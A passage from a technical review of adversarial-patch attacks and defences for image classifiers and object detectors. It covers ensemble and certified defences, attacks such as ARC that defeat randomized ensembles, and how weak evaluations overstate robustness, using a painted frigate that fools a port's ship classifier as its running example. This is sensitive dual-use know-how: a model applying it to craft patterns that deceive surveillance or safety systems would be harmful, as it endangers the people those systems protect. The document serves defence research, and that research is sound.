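| Ten detectors, shuffled pixels only | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| Ten detectors, both | 0.195 | 0.424 |

Neither part lowers the attack success rate much alone, but together they cut it by almost three quarters. The combination also reduces the detector's precision on clean images by a quarter.

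Part of the protection comes from how the system combines the ten answers. In these tests it kept every object that any detector found, so a patch could hide a sign only by hiding it from all ten. If the detectors failed independently and each missed the sign 85% of the time, all ten would miss it together only 20% of the time. An attack success rate of 0.195 therefore doesn't show that the individual detectors resist the patch.

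Keeping every detection also lets in many false ones, which explains much of the lost precision. The final version, AdROD-I, keeps all detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. Of the rest, it keeps only the ten on which the detectors disagree most, because an attacked object tends to cause more disagreement than an ordinary false alarm. It then merges the result with the original detector's. This raised the mAP50 to 0.541 and left the attack success rate at 0.195, but it takes about 13 times the computation of a single detector. On a small onboard computer, processing speed fell from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second.

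AdROD-II, a mode that needs less computation, starts the ensemble only when an object the car has been tracking suddenly disappears. It adds almost no computation until then and averaged 13.9 frames per second in an outdoor test. It can't help if the patch hides the object from the start.

In that outdoor test, a printed patch fooled the undefended detector on every frame taken between 8 and 4 metres from the sign. AdROD-I lowered the average attack success rate over all distances to 0.025. It was less effective on recordings from another organisation's car, whose wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. On those recordings, the rate fell from 0.759 to 0.310 for one patch and from 0.719 to 0.219 for another.

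A ship classifier has to give one answer per photograph, so it can't keep every detection. A port could use a similar rule, treating a ship as military if any ensemble member classifies it that way. A painted frigate would then have to fool every member, but any member's mistake on a civilian ship would cause a false alarm. The rule would also make the opposite attack, painting a civilian ship to look military, easier. AdROD has the same weakness, since Wu and colleagues don't try to defend against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

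### Patches the defender didn't train for

AdROD trains on no patches, so it cannot overfit to a particular one. Wu and colleagues compared it with a detector they adversarially trained on patched stop signs. The next table gives the range of attack success rates for each kind of object, across four attacks on stop signs and two on each of the others.

| Attacked object | No defence | Adversarially trained on stop signs | AdROD-I |
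|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.38 to 0.85 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Person | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Traffic light | 0.44 to 0.73 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Car | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

On stop signs, the adversarially trained detector beat AdROD-I against all four attacks, with a single pass through one network. On people, it was hardly better than no defence, and it was worse against one of the two patches. The comparison confirms that the protection from adversarial training is narrow, though it is a little unfair, because a defender worried about people and cars would put patches on those in training too.

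The kind of pattern matters as well as the object. When Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with a semi-transparent overlay instead of a solid patch, AdROD did better than the detector trained on patched stop signs at opacities up to 30%, but every detector did badly above that.

The attacker optimised all the patches in the table against the undefended detector, so the tests of both AdROD and adversarial training are transfer tests.

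### Do more surrogate models weaken the attack?

Wu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can use the hypernetwork to generate his own detectors. He optimises one patch using the average loss over the undefended detector and either two or ten generated ones, with their pixel shuffles. The researchers then test the patch on ten detectors generated from noise the attacker has never seen.

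| Models used to make the patch | Success on the undefended detector | Success on AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector only | 0.728 | 0.195 |
| Undefended and two generated detectors | 0.621 | 0.257 |
| Undefended and ten generated detectors | 0.222 | 0.153 |

A patch optimised against two generated detectors did somewhat better against AdROD-I than the transferred patch, but one optimised against ten did worse than both. Wu and colleagues explain that optimisation gets harder when one patch has to hide the object from more detectors, and they conclude that AdROD is robust to such attacks.

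The explanation is plausible, but it describes a weakness in the attacker's search, because the number of surrogates is the attacker's choice and doesn't change the system under attack. The patch made with ten generated detectors did worse than the simplest patch on both targets (0.222 against 0.728 and 0.153 against 0.195), so an attacker who had both would use the simple one. The optimiser either got stuck or was lowering a loss that has little to do with hiding the sign.

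If the average weighted every model equally, the undefended detector made up a third of the objective with two generated detectors and an eleventh with ten. That could explain why success on that detector fell so far. But the weight it lost went to generated detectors like those in AdROD, so success on AdROD should have risen. When Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator of faint changes against more networks, its results across those networks improved.

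Attackers with two surrogates did slightly worse when they also had a stock of previously generated weights (0.245) than when they didn't (0.257). This is another sign of a weak search, because extra knowledge can't hurt a competent attacker, who can ignore it. But the difference is only about three stop signs and may be due to chance.

Because AdROD-I looks for disagreement, a further test gave the attacker a second goal of making his surrogate detectors agree. Every version of this attack did worse against AdROD-I than the same attack without the extra goal. Since the attacker can leave the goal out, the result rules out one idea for a better attack but is little evidence about others.

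The most reliable figure is therefore 0.257, which is a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. AdROD may really be robust. The patch made with two generated detectors still worked on 62% of signs with the undefended detector but on only 26% with AdROD-I, so the random draws clearly made it less effective. But nobody has yet shown that a better optimiser would also fail. An obvious test would start from the patch that already works on the undefended detector and add generated detectors gradually.

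### Shuffling the layers of two networks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, build many classifiers from a few trained networks. They train M networks with the same L layers, then assemble each new classifier by choosing, for each layer, one of the M networks at random to supply it. This gives M^L combinations, so two networks with 50 layers each would give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. For each image, the system draws ten combinations and averages their outputs.

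These classifiers are much less varied than one would expect from their number. With two networks, two randomly chosen combinations share half their layers on average, and an attacker who knows both networks knows every layer that any combination can use.

On CIFAR-10, a single undefended ResNet-50 classified 36.4% of images correctly under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack, compared with 70.9% for the random combinations. However, the attacker optimised directly against the undefended network, but attacked only one of the random system's combinations and then faced ten others. The table gives the random system's accuracy when the attacker targets more combinations at once.

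| Combinations attacked | Single-step attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 70.9% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 65.3% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 60.9% | 82.3% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 60.2% | 81.7% |

Here, unlike with AdROD, more surrogates strengthen the attack, as one would expect, except for the single-step attack with 15 combinations. Lee and colleagues argue that the system remains robust because nobody can attack every combination.

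Instead of attacking every combination, the attacker can draw new ones at each step and follow their average gradient. Expectation over transformation does the same with a patch's positions and angles. Lee and colleagues don't report such an attack. They also describe hiding the gradient as an advantage of their method, which is a bad sign, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past several defences that relied on random gradients.

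The permitted changes were also tiny. Lee and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1 and limited changes to 0.01. If that limit applies to the scaled values, it equals about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels. Doubling the limit reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 39.2%, even when the attack targeted only one combination.

### Choosing between two trained networks

Meunier and colleagues proved that choosing a classifier at random can, in theory, help the defender. One training method that followed from this idea, boosted adversarial training, seemed to deliver a large improvement. It trains a second network on attacks made against an ordinary adversarially trained network. The system then picks one of the two at random for each image.

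Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) tested the method in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The usual attack raises the members' average loss, weighted by the probability of drawing each one. Their example with two linear classifiers shows that this can produce a change to the input that fools neither member. They prove that, for linear classifiers, the attack is equivalent to attacking a single blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

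Their own attack, called ARC, goes through the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the system draws most often.
2. Find the direction that takes the image across this member's decision boundary in the shortest distance.
3. Add just enough of that direction to the current change to fool this member, and scale the result to fit the limit.
4. Keep the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Then go on to the next member.

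ARC attacks deep networks in small steps, approximating each network by a linear one near the current image at each step. It is guaranteed to fool at least one member if all the members are linear, classify the image correctly and can be fooled within the limit.

The next table compares one adversarially trained network with a random pair. The attacks make faint changes across the whole image, up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

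| Networks and images | One network | Random pair, attack on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent gain of 12 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 5 points. The same happened with every network and every set of images that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried. Under ARC, the defender did best by always using the first network, and using the second at all weakened the defense.

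Running the old attack for longer wouldn't have revealed the problem. With ten random restarts, the ResNet-20 pair seemed slightly more robust, at 63.0%. The restarts found changes with a higher average loss, but those changes fooled the members less often.

Another random ensemble drew from three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. Patterns made for one network rarely fooled the others, which were still right on about 87% of the attacked images. The ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy under the attack on the average loss, but only 14.9% under ARC, an average of about 0.45 correct networks out of three per image. One faint pattern could therefore fool nearly every member, despite the poor transfer between them.

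This matters for AdROD because Wu and colleagues also averaged the loss over their surrogates. An attack that targets the generated detectors one at a time might find patches that the average missed. ARC would need some changes to do this, since the published version works on classifiers and on one image at a time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag still think choosing a member at random is worth pursuing because it needs little computation. In 2023 they worked out when it can help and how to find the best probability of choosing each member, and they proposed a new way to train the members.

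### One vote for each strip of the image

An ensemble can also limit how much of the image each member receives. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a single classifier to one narrow vertical band of the photograph at a time, with everything else blanked out. The classifier's output for each band counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction. The method is a version of randomised smoothing without the randomness, since there are few enough bands to try them all.

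Suppose a photograph is 224 pixels wide and each band is 19. A band can start at any column, wrapping round at the right edge, so there are 224 bands and 224 votes. Now put a patch 32 columns wide on columns 101 to 132. A band touches the patch if it starts anywhere from column 83 to column 132, which makes 50 bands. In general, a patch of width m touches

m + s − 1

bands of width s.

The other 174 bands contain the same pixels as before, so the classifier's votes on them don't change. At worst, the attacker moves all 50 votes within reach from the right class to the runner-up. Each moved vote shrinks the lead by two, so the attack can't overturn a lead of more than 100.

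If a patch can change at most 50 of the 224 votes, and there are only two classes and no abstentions, a photograph of a frigate needs at least 163 votes for "military" to be certified. With 170, the attacker can reduce the count to 120 against 104, and the frigate is still classified as military. With 160, he might reduce it to 110 against 114 and change the result. The photograph with 160 votes therefore gets no certificate, although a real patch may well fail to change all 50 votes.

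This guarantee holds however the attacker made the patch, because it relies only on counting the bands that the patch touches and assuming that all their votes are wrong. It therefore covers universal and image-specific patches, whether they come from direct optimisation, a generator or a method not yet invented. It also covers joint attacks. If three classifiers each have a certificate for a photograph, no patch of the stated size can change any of the three answers, even if the attacker combines their gradients.

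Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound.

The first results came with a large loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels (2.4% of the image), Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images, and accuracy without an attack was 83.8%. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, they certified only 13.9%, and accuracy without an attack was 44.6%. A narrow strip of a photograph often doesn't contain enough information to tell a thousand classes apart.

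The method also has to run the classifier once for every band. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), vision transformers later reduced this computation and certified more images without a large loss of accuracy on clean images. These networks process an image as a set of small squares and can skip the blank ones.

The guarantee doesn't cover faint changes across the whole image, which reach every band at once. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, their system was somewhat less accurate than an undefended classifier.

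### Covering the patch with a mask

Showing each member *most* of the image preserves more accuracy. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, covers part of the photograph with a mask and classifies the rest. It uses a set of masks arranged so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. The procedure has two rounds:

1. Classify the image without a mask, then with each mask in turn. If every answer agrees, return it.
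2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose answer differs from the unmasked one and add every possible second mask. If all these new answers match that masked image's answer, return it. If no masked image passes, return the answer for the unmasked image.

The proof requires the classifier to be right on the *clean* photograph under every pair of masks. Suppose it is, and a patch makes a frigate look civilian. The mask that hides the patch produces the same picture as it would on the clean photograph, so the classifier answers "military", and it still does under any second mask. A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer back to "military". As with the bands, the argument holds whatever pattern the patch contains.

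This works only if the classifier can still classify partly masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image.

| Network and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a real patch |
|---|---|---|
| Wide network, ordinary training | 1.7% | 72.8% |
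| Wide network, trained on masked images | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on masked images | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The real patches targeted the undefended networks, so the last column is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. For the ordinary ResNet-50, worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 4.8% to 74.6%. Training on masked images narrowed the range to between 60.0% and 85.7%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.6 for the wide network. This training resembles adversarial training, except that the network learns to do without part of the image rather than to resist a pattern. The results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

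The check takes 666 passes through the network for each image, one for each of 36 masks and one for each pair of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid the pairs by arranging one round of masks so that k of them cover any patch. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, their system returns that class, because the k masks that hide the patch should give the right answer. But a patch that changed exactly k of the other answers could make a wrong class appear k times, so the certificate is sound only if its conditions exclude that case.

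A system that only has to detect an attack can use a simpler check. It compares the classifier's answer on the full image with its answer under each single mask and raises a warning if any differ. If a patch has changed the answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct one, provided the classifier was right on the clean photograph under every single mask. This may be enough for a port, since a person can look at any photograph that triggers a warning, though harmless photographs can trigger warnings too.

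### Certificates for photographs that may already be attacked

Researchers usually compute certificates on clean test images. A port doesn't have a clean photograph of a frigate painted with an adversarial pattern, so it can't tell whether the certificate's guarantee applies to that ship.

With bands, the lead in votes can sometimes show that a patch has not changed the answer. If the photograph received has a lead of more than 100, no patch of the assumed size could overturn the answer. Removing an existing patch is also a change of that size, so the clean photograph must have had the same answer. But an attacker can reduce the lead by up to 100, so the clean photograph needs a lead of more than 200 to guarantee a certificate after an attack. With two classes, that means at least 213 of the 224 votes.

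A single patch cannot fool the classifier under every one of PatchCleanser's masks. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that a photograph never passes PatchCleanser's test if a patch has changed the classifier's answer. To pass, the photograph must get the same answer under all masks, but the classifier gives a different answer under the mask that hides the patch. Their system uses up to four masks at once to distinguish images with no harmful patch, one, or more. On ImageNet, it reached 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each about 0.5% of the image and a quarter of the usual test size. An earlier method, PatchCURE, certified none of the attacked images.

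### How large a patch can the proof cover?

All these guarantees depend on patch size. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) follows common practice on ImageNet and uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. Gittings and colleagues used much larger patches against Vax-a-Net, covering 10% and 25% of the image, so the certified figures aren't comparable with their results.

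*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) criticises PatchGuard, another certified defence, for giving no protection against patches even slightly larger than the size it was set up for. Voting over bands degrades more gradually. The same classifier can handle several patch sizes, and a wider patch requires a larger lead in votes.

A weaker guarantee can cover larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right class stays among the k most likely ones. On ImageNet, it certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against patches 96 pixels wide. This guarantee is useful when there are a thousand classes. A ship classifier with only two classes always has the right one in its top two, so it needs the stricter guarantee that the right class ranks first.

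Most of the proofs also assume a single square or rectangular patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that real disturbances may be irregular or spread over several places. In the example with 224 bands, two separate patches of 32 columns can touch 100 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 200.

For a painted frigate, the size limit is the main obstacle. With bands of 19 columns, even a unanimous vote can't certify a patch wider than 93 columns, and a ship photographed from the side can fill 150 of the image's 224 columns. Horizontal bands would work better for a long, low pattern, since one 20 rows high would touch only 38 bands. But most of the remaining bands would show only sea and sky, which are little help in telling whether the ship is military. Masks have the same problem, because a mask large enough to hide a pattern along the whole hull also hides most of the ship.

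## How can one tell whether a reported defence would hold?

The most reliable check is to optimise new patterns against the finished defence, using several kinds of search, and measure how far its accuracy falls. A certificate makes this unnecessary, but current certificates don't cover a pattern as long as a frigate's hull. Defenders can only test such large patterns with attacks, and a weak attack can make a defence look far better than it is.

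### Patterns made without the defence

The weakest tests reuse patterns made against an undefended model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports such tests separately from its adaptive attacks and describes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as weaker but more realistic. That may be true of most attackers today, but a navy that keeps a pattern on a hull for years has time to find out which defence a port uses, and anyone can test patterns against a published defence.

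*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* shows that a defence can seem much stronger than it is when tested only with patterns made for another model. The researchers optimised the texture of a shirt and trousers so that a Faster R-CNN detector would miss the person wearing them. Against a texture made for the undefended detector, a version adversarially trained on faint changes kept an average precision of 63% for finding people. When the researchers optimised the texture against the trained version itself, its average precision fell to 6%. With printed clothes, the same switch raised the attack success rate from 5% to 77%.

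### Searches that stop too early

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines why projected gradient descent often makes classifiers seem more robust than they are. The standard version takes steps of a fixed size, and the loss tends to level off after a few of them, so a large number of steps doesn't prove that an attack is strong.

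Their own version adjusts the step size during the search, starting with steps twice as long as the permitted change. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two forms of this search and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. They didn't test patches, but a patch search takes the same kind of gradient steps and can stall in the same way.

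A defender can check whether the attack used in testing was too weak by doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and by trying several step sizes and starting patterns. Metzen and colleagues found the weakness in one of their own patch-trained classifiers only when they started the search from pieces of photographs.

### Gradients that vanish

A search can fail because a single classifier is too confident, just as it can with ensembles that average confidences. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − c, where c is the confidence in the correct class. If c is close enough to one, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the confidences but not the predicted class, so large logits don't make a classifier robust.

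Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so projected gradient descent achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was enough to give a much more accurate result.

They also propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

−(logit of correct class − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

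This needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a classifier that only separates military from civilian ships. There, the attacker can instead minimise the gap between the two logits. If he uses only the sign of the gradient, the scale of the logits doesn't affect his steps.

Two more checks work for any classifier. One is to run an attack that uses no gradients. If it lowers accuracy more than the gradient search does, the gradient search has failed. The other is to enlarge the patch until it covers the whole image. No classifier can recognise an object that is completely covered, so if accuracy stays high, the attack contains a mistake.

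### One size, one place, one patch

In the study of adversarial clothes, enlarged patches defeated the signal filter only when the researchers optimised them with the filter in place. With the filter, the detector's average precision stayed above 60% against enlarged patches made for the undefended detector. Trying larger patches therefore isn't enough unless the tester optimises a new patch for each size.

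The number of patches can matter as much. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) tested Themis, a defence that assumes at most one patch per image. Its accuracy at distinguishing attacked ImageNet photographs from clean ones, where guessing would give 50%, fell from 98% with one patch to 64% with two and 58% with four.

Testing a defence with only one attack method is also risky. *IAP* (2025) ran several attacks against six patch defences. One older attack succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the defence. Every attack except the paper's own was ineffective against at least one defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have declared the defence safe.

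### Eleven defences under the same attacks

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences that earlier researchers had tested under different conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each to 1,000 photographs. Most of the patches hide people from the detector, and a few make it report a person who isn't there.

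Nine of the defences have no certificate. They try to find the patch and cover or repaint it before the image reaches the detector. For each defence, the table gives the detectors' average precision for finding people, first averaged over all the hiding attacks and detectors, then for the worst combination of attack and detector. Without a defence, the average was 31% with patches and 93% on clean images.

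| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst case | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas unlike those in clean images | 77% | 56% | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Areas that don't fit their surroundings | 76% | 41% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 76% | 47% | Affected |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 72% | 30% | Easily bypassed |
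| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class of object | 63% | 27% | Affected |
| SAC | Patches, using a trained segmentation model | 61% | 21% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Areas with high entropy (irregular detail) | 59% | 19% | Little affected |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 57% | 6% | Little affected |
| DIFFender | Patches, using an image generator | 56% | 12% | Less affected than NutNet |

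Zheng and colleagues describe the main tests as white-box and worst-case. That is correct for the detectors, but the attacker optimised the patches without the defences in place, so the two columns of percentages come from reused patches.

The last column shows results when the attacker knew the defence. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes these attacks. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, the researchers repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss. For LGS, they made the patch smoother. Adaptive attacks weakened both SAC and Adyolo, which use adversarial training to learn what patches look like.

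The good result for PAD is less convincing than it looks because the researchers couldn't trace gradients through the large segmentation model it relies on. They instead used a substitute attack that makes the patch resemble its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random defences are relatively robust because they are hard to optimise against, but complexity and randomness can also mask gradients. An attacker can often get round masked gradients by using the simpler stand-in function that Tramèr and colleagues describe, or by averaging over many random draws.

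Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for Jedi and Zmask. These defences look for properties that a patch seems to need to work, so a patch without them should do less damage. But the adversarial clothes cut a Jedi-protected detector's precision to 5%, even though the researchers had optimised the clothes' texture against the undefended detector. Jedi may have done well in the benchmark partly because the patches were small.

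The choice of measure can also make a defence look better than it is. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate. In a test with printed patches, PAD did worse than many other defences because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. A tester should therefore measure whether the final answer is right.

Zheng and colleagues also retrained three defences on part of their collection. SAC's precision against a patch type left out of the training rose from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18% to 22%. These tests used existing patches, so they don't show how the retrained defences would do against newly made ones. Each patch in the benchmark also targets a single detector, so the benchmark contains no patches made to fool several detectors at once.

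### An attack adapted to one defence and tried on others

SpaNN, proposed by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, flags images that contain a patch. It takes the signals from an early layer of the protected network, marks those above a cut-off, and groups neighbouring marks into clusters, repeating this for 20 cut-offs from zero to 95% of the strongest signal. A small network then uses the changes in the clusters between cut-offs to decide whether there is a patch. If a defence has only one cut-off, an attacker who knows it can try to keep the patch's signals below it, which is harder with 20.

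For the adaptive attack, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to hide people while keeping SpaNN's alarm score low:

(1 − γ) · attack loss + γ · SpaNN's score

The researchers tried seven values of γ between 0 and 0.95, with five patches for each. Higher values made the patches harder for SpaNN to detect but also less effective at hiding people. Where the attack got past SpaNN, the attack's effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate, and they conclude that SpaNN is robust.

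The same patches also got past four defences that the attack had not targeted. Jedi and Themis detected far fewer of them than their own papers had reported for adaptive attacks. NAPGuard's detection rate held up at most values of γ but dropped sharply at 0.95. Testers should therefore also try patches adapted to other defences, since these may be stronger than the attack designed for the defence being tested.

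Some of this drop may be harmless. Jedi, Themis and a third defence, ObjectSeeker, were set up to raise an alarm only if covering part of the image changes the detector's output. A patch that fails to hide anyone causes no such change, so these defences miss it, but the miss does no harm. This can't explain the result for NAPGuard, which looks for the patch itself.

A defender needs to know how often a patch both works and goes undetected. This can't be calculated from separate figures for effectiveness and detection. If a patch works on 40% of images and the defence detects it on 70%, the share of images on which it works undetected could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

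The attack may also have been too weak. The outputs of cut-offs and clustering change in jumps, so their exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Byrd Victorica and colleagues give the attack's loss but don't explain how they got a useful gradient through these steps. A search without gradients would be a good check.

### What can six photographs show?

Even a strong attack gives an unreliable figure if the tester tries it on only a few images. In the Norwegian experiments, one pattern fooled the classifier it was made for on five of six frigates and fooled three others on none. If a pattern's true success rate is r, the probability of no success on six independent photographs is

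(1 − r)⁶

If there are no successes in six attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from zero to about 46%. At a true rate of about 46%, the chance of seeing no successes is 2.5%, which is the chance of error allowed on each side. For five successes in six, the interval runs from about 36% to 99.6%.

The two intervals overlap, but the classifiers were tested on the same photographs, so it is more useful to compare the results photograph by photograph. Five photographs fooled only one classifier, and each time it was the first. If the classifiers were equally easy to fool, the probability that all five would fool the same one is 2/32, or about 6%. The classifiers probably differ, but six photographs aren't enough to be sure.

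With about 400 photographs, the margin of error for a pattern's measured success rate is at most five percentage points. If a pattern fails on all 100 photographs in a test, its true success rate is probably below 4%.

These figures assume independent photographs. In the printed-clothes test, all the published success rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 video frames. A success rate of 65% would then have an interval of about 56% to 73%. But the frames show two people wearing the same clothes, so the uncertainty for other people and other prints is larger. Photographs of one frigate taken on the same day are not independent either. The tester also needs several patterns and several trained copies of each classifier, because any single pattern or copy may be unusually weak or strong.

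### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have trained a new patch generator against patch-trained classifiers and ensembles together. The study of adversarial clothes comes closest. Besides the textures made for one detector, it includes a texture optimised against three detectors jointly. The table shows average precision for finding people in simulated images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

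| Detector | Texture made for undefended | Made for adversarially trained | Made for filtered | Made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.7% | 6.0% | 69.1% | 11.1% |
| With signal filter | 7.6% | 22.3% | 0.9% | 3.7% |

The joint texture is slightly weaker than the best texture for each detector, but it works on all three. Printed on clothes, it hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in 65% of frames, and from the other two in at least 96%. It also succeeded in 70% to 96% of frames against seven defences not used to make it.

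This is strong evidence that separate defences, even together, don't protect against a joint attack. But the adversarial training used only faint changes, and the researchers attacked each detector separately, not as an ensemble. They also optimised the texture directly, without a generator, and tested detectors instead of classifiers.

### A test that would answer the question

A direct test could use ships or any other set of photographs:

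1. **Train the classifiers.** Choose three families of network and train several copies of each, some normally and some on patches recomputed as the network changes. Combine networks from different families into undefended and patch-trained ensembles. Keep a fourth family for testing transfer.
2. **Separate the photographs.** Divide them by ship, so that no frigate appears in both training and testing. Use about 1,000 for testing.
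3. **Train new generators.** Start from random weights, with the defended models frozen. Train one generator on the average loss over all the models and another on the worst case.
4. **Attack each system separately.** Train a generator against every single classifier and every ensemble, using the ensemble's actual rule for combining answers. For ensembles, also try an attack such as *MORA*, which changes the members' weights during the search.
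5. **Optimise pixels directly.** Use the same patch area, several starting patterns and enough steps that more make no difference. This shows whether the generator searched poorly or produced too little variety.
6. **Vary the patch.** Repeat the attacks with patches larger than those in training, in new positions and in the shape of a hull. Include a checkerboard as a control.
7. **Print the strongest patterns.** Photograph them at several distances and angles, with a printed checkerboard for comparison.

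For the worst case in step 3, the generator should maximise its average score against whichever model resists it best. An attacker would paint the best pattern rather than an average one, so the tester should also generate many patterns, choose the one that scores best on the training photographs, and report its score on the test photographs.

Testing on a family of networks left out of the generator's training is worthwhile because training a generator against several classifiers at once can improve transfer. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared generators trained against one classifier with generators trained against three. Using three raised the attack success rate by 10% on average for ImageNet classes that the generator had not trained on, and by 5% on specialised image collections.

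A few photographs from one spot wouldn't be enough to test a defence against the printed patterns. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, printed patches did less damage at greater distances. Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AdvScene* to reconstruct real scenes on a computer, so that a tester can map the distances and viewpoints at which one fixed patch works. They calibrate the reconstruction with real photographs. For a ship, this method would require far less time at sea.

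The next table shows how to read the results, using the strongest attack found for each system.

| Defence | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch training | Accuracy stays close to that with a checkerboard of the same size | New patterns lower accuracy almost to that of undefended classifiers |
| Ensemble of undefended classifiers | Clearly more accurate than its best member | More accurate only against patterns made for one member |
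| Ensemble of patch-trained classifiers | Clearly more accurate than its best member and than one larger patch-trained network | No more accurate than either |

With 1,000 test photographs, a difference of less than about four percentage points between two systems could be due to chance. The attack also has to fool the undefended classifiers, because otherwise it is too weak to test the defences. If direct optimisation does much more damage than the generator, the tester should judge the defence by the direct attack. If the joint pattern does more damage to a classifier than the pattern made for that classifier alone, the single-model search missed a stronger pattern and needs repeating.
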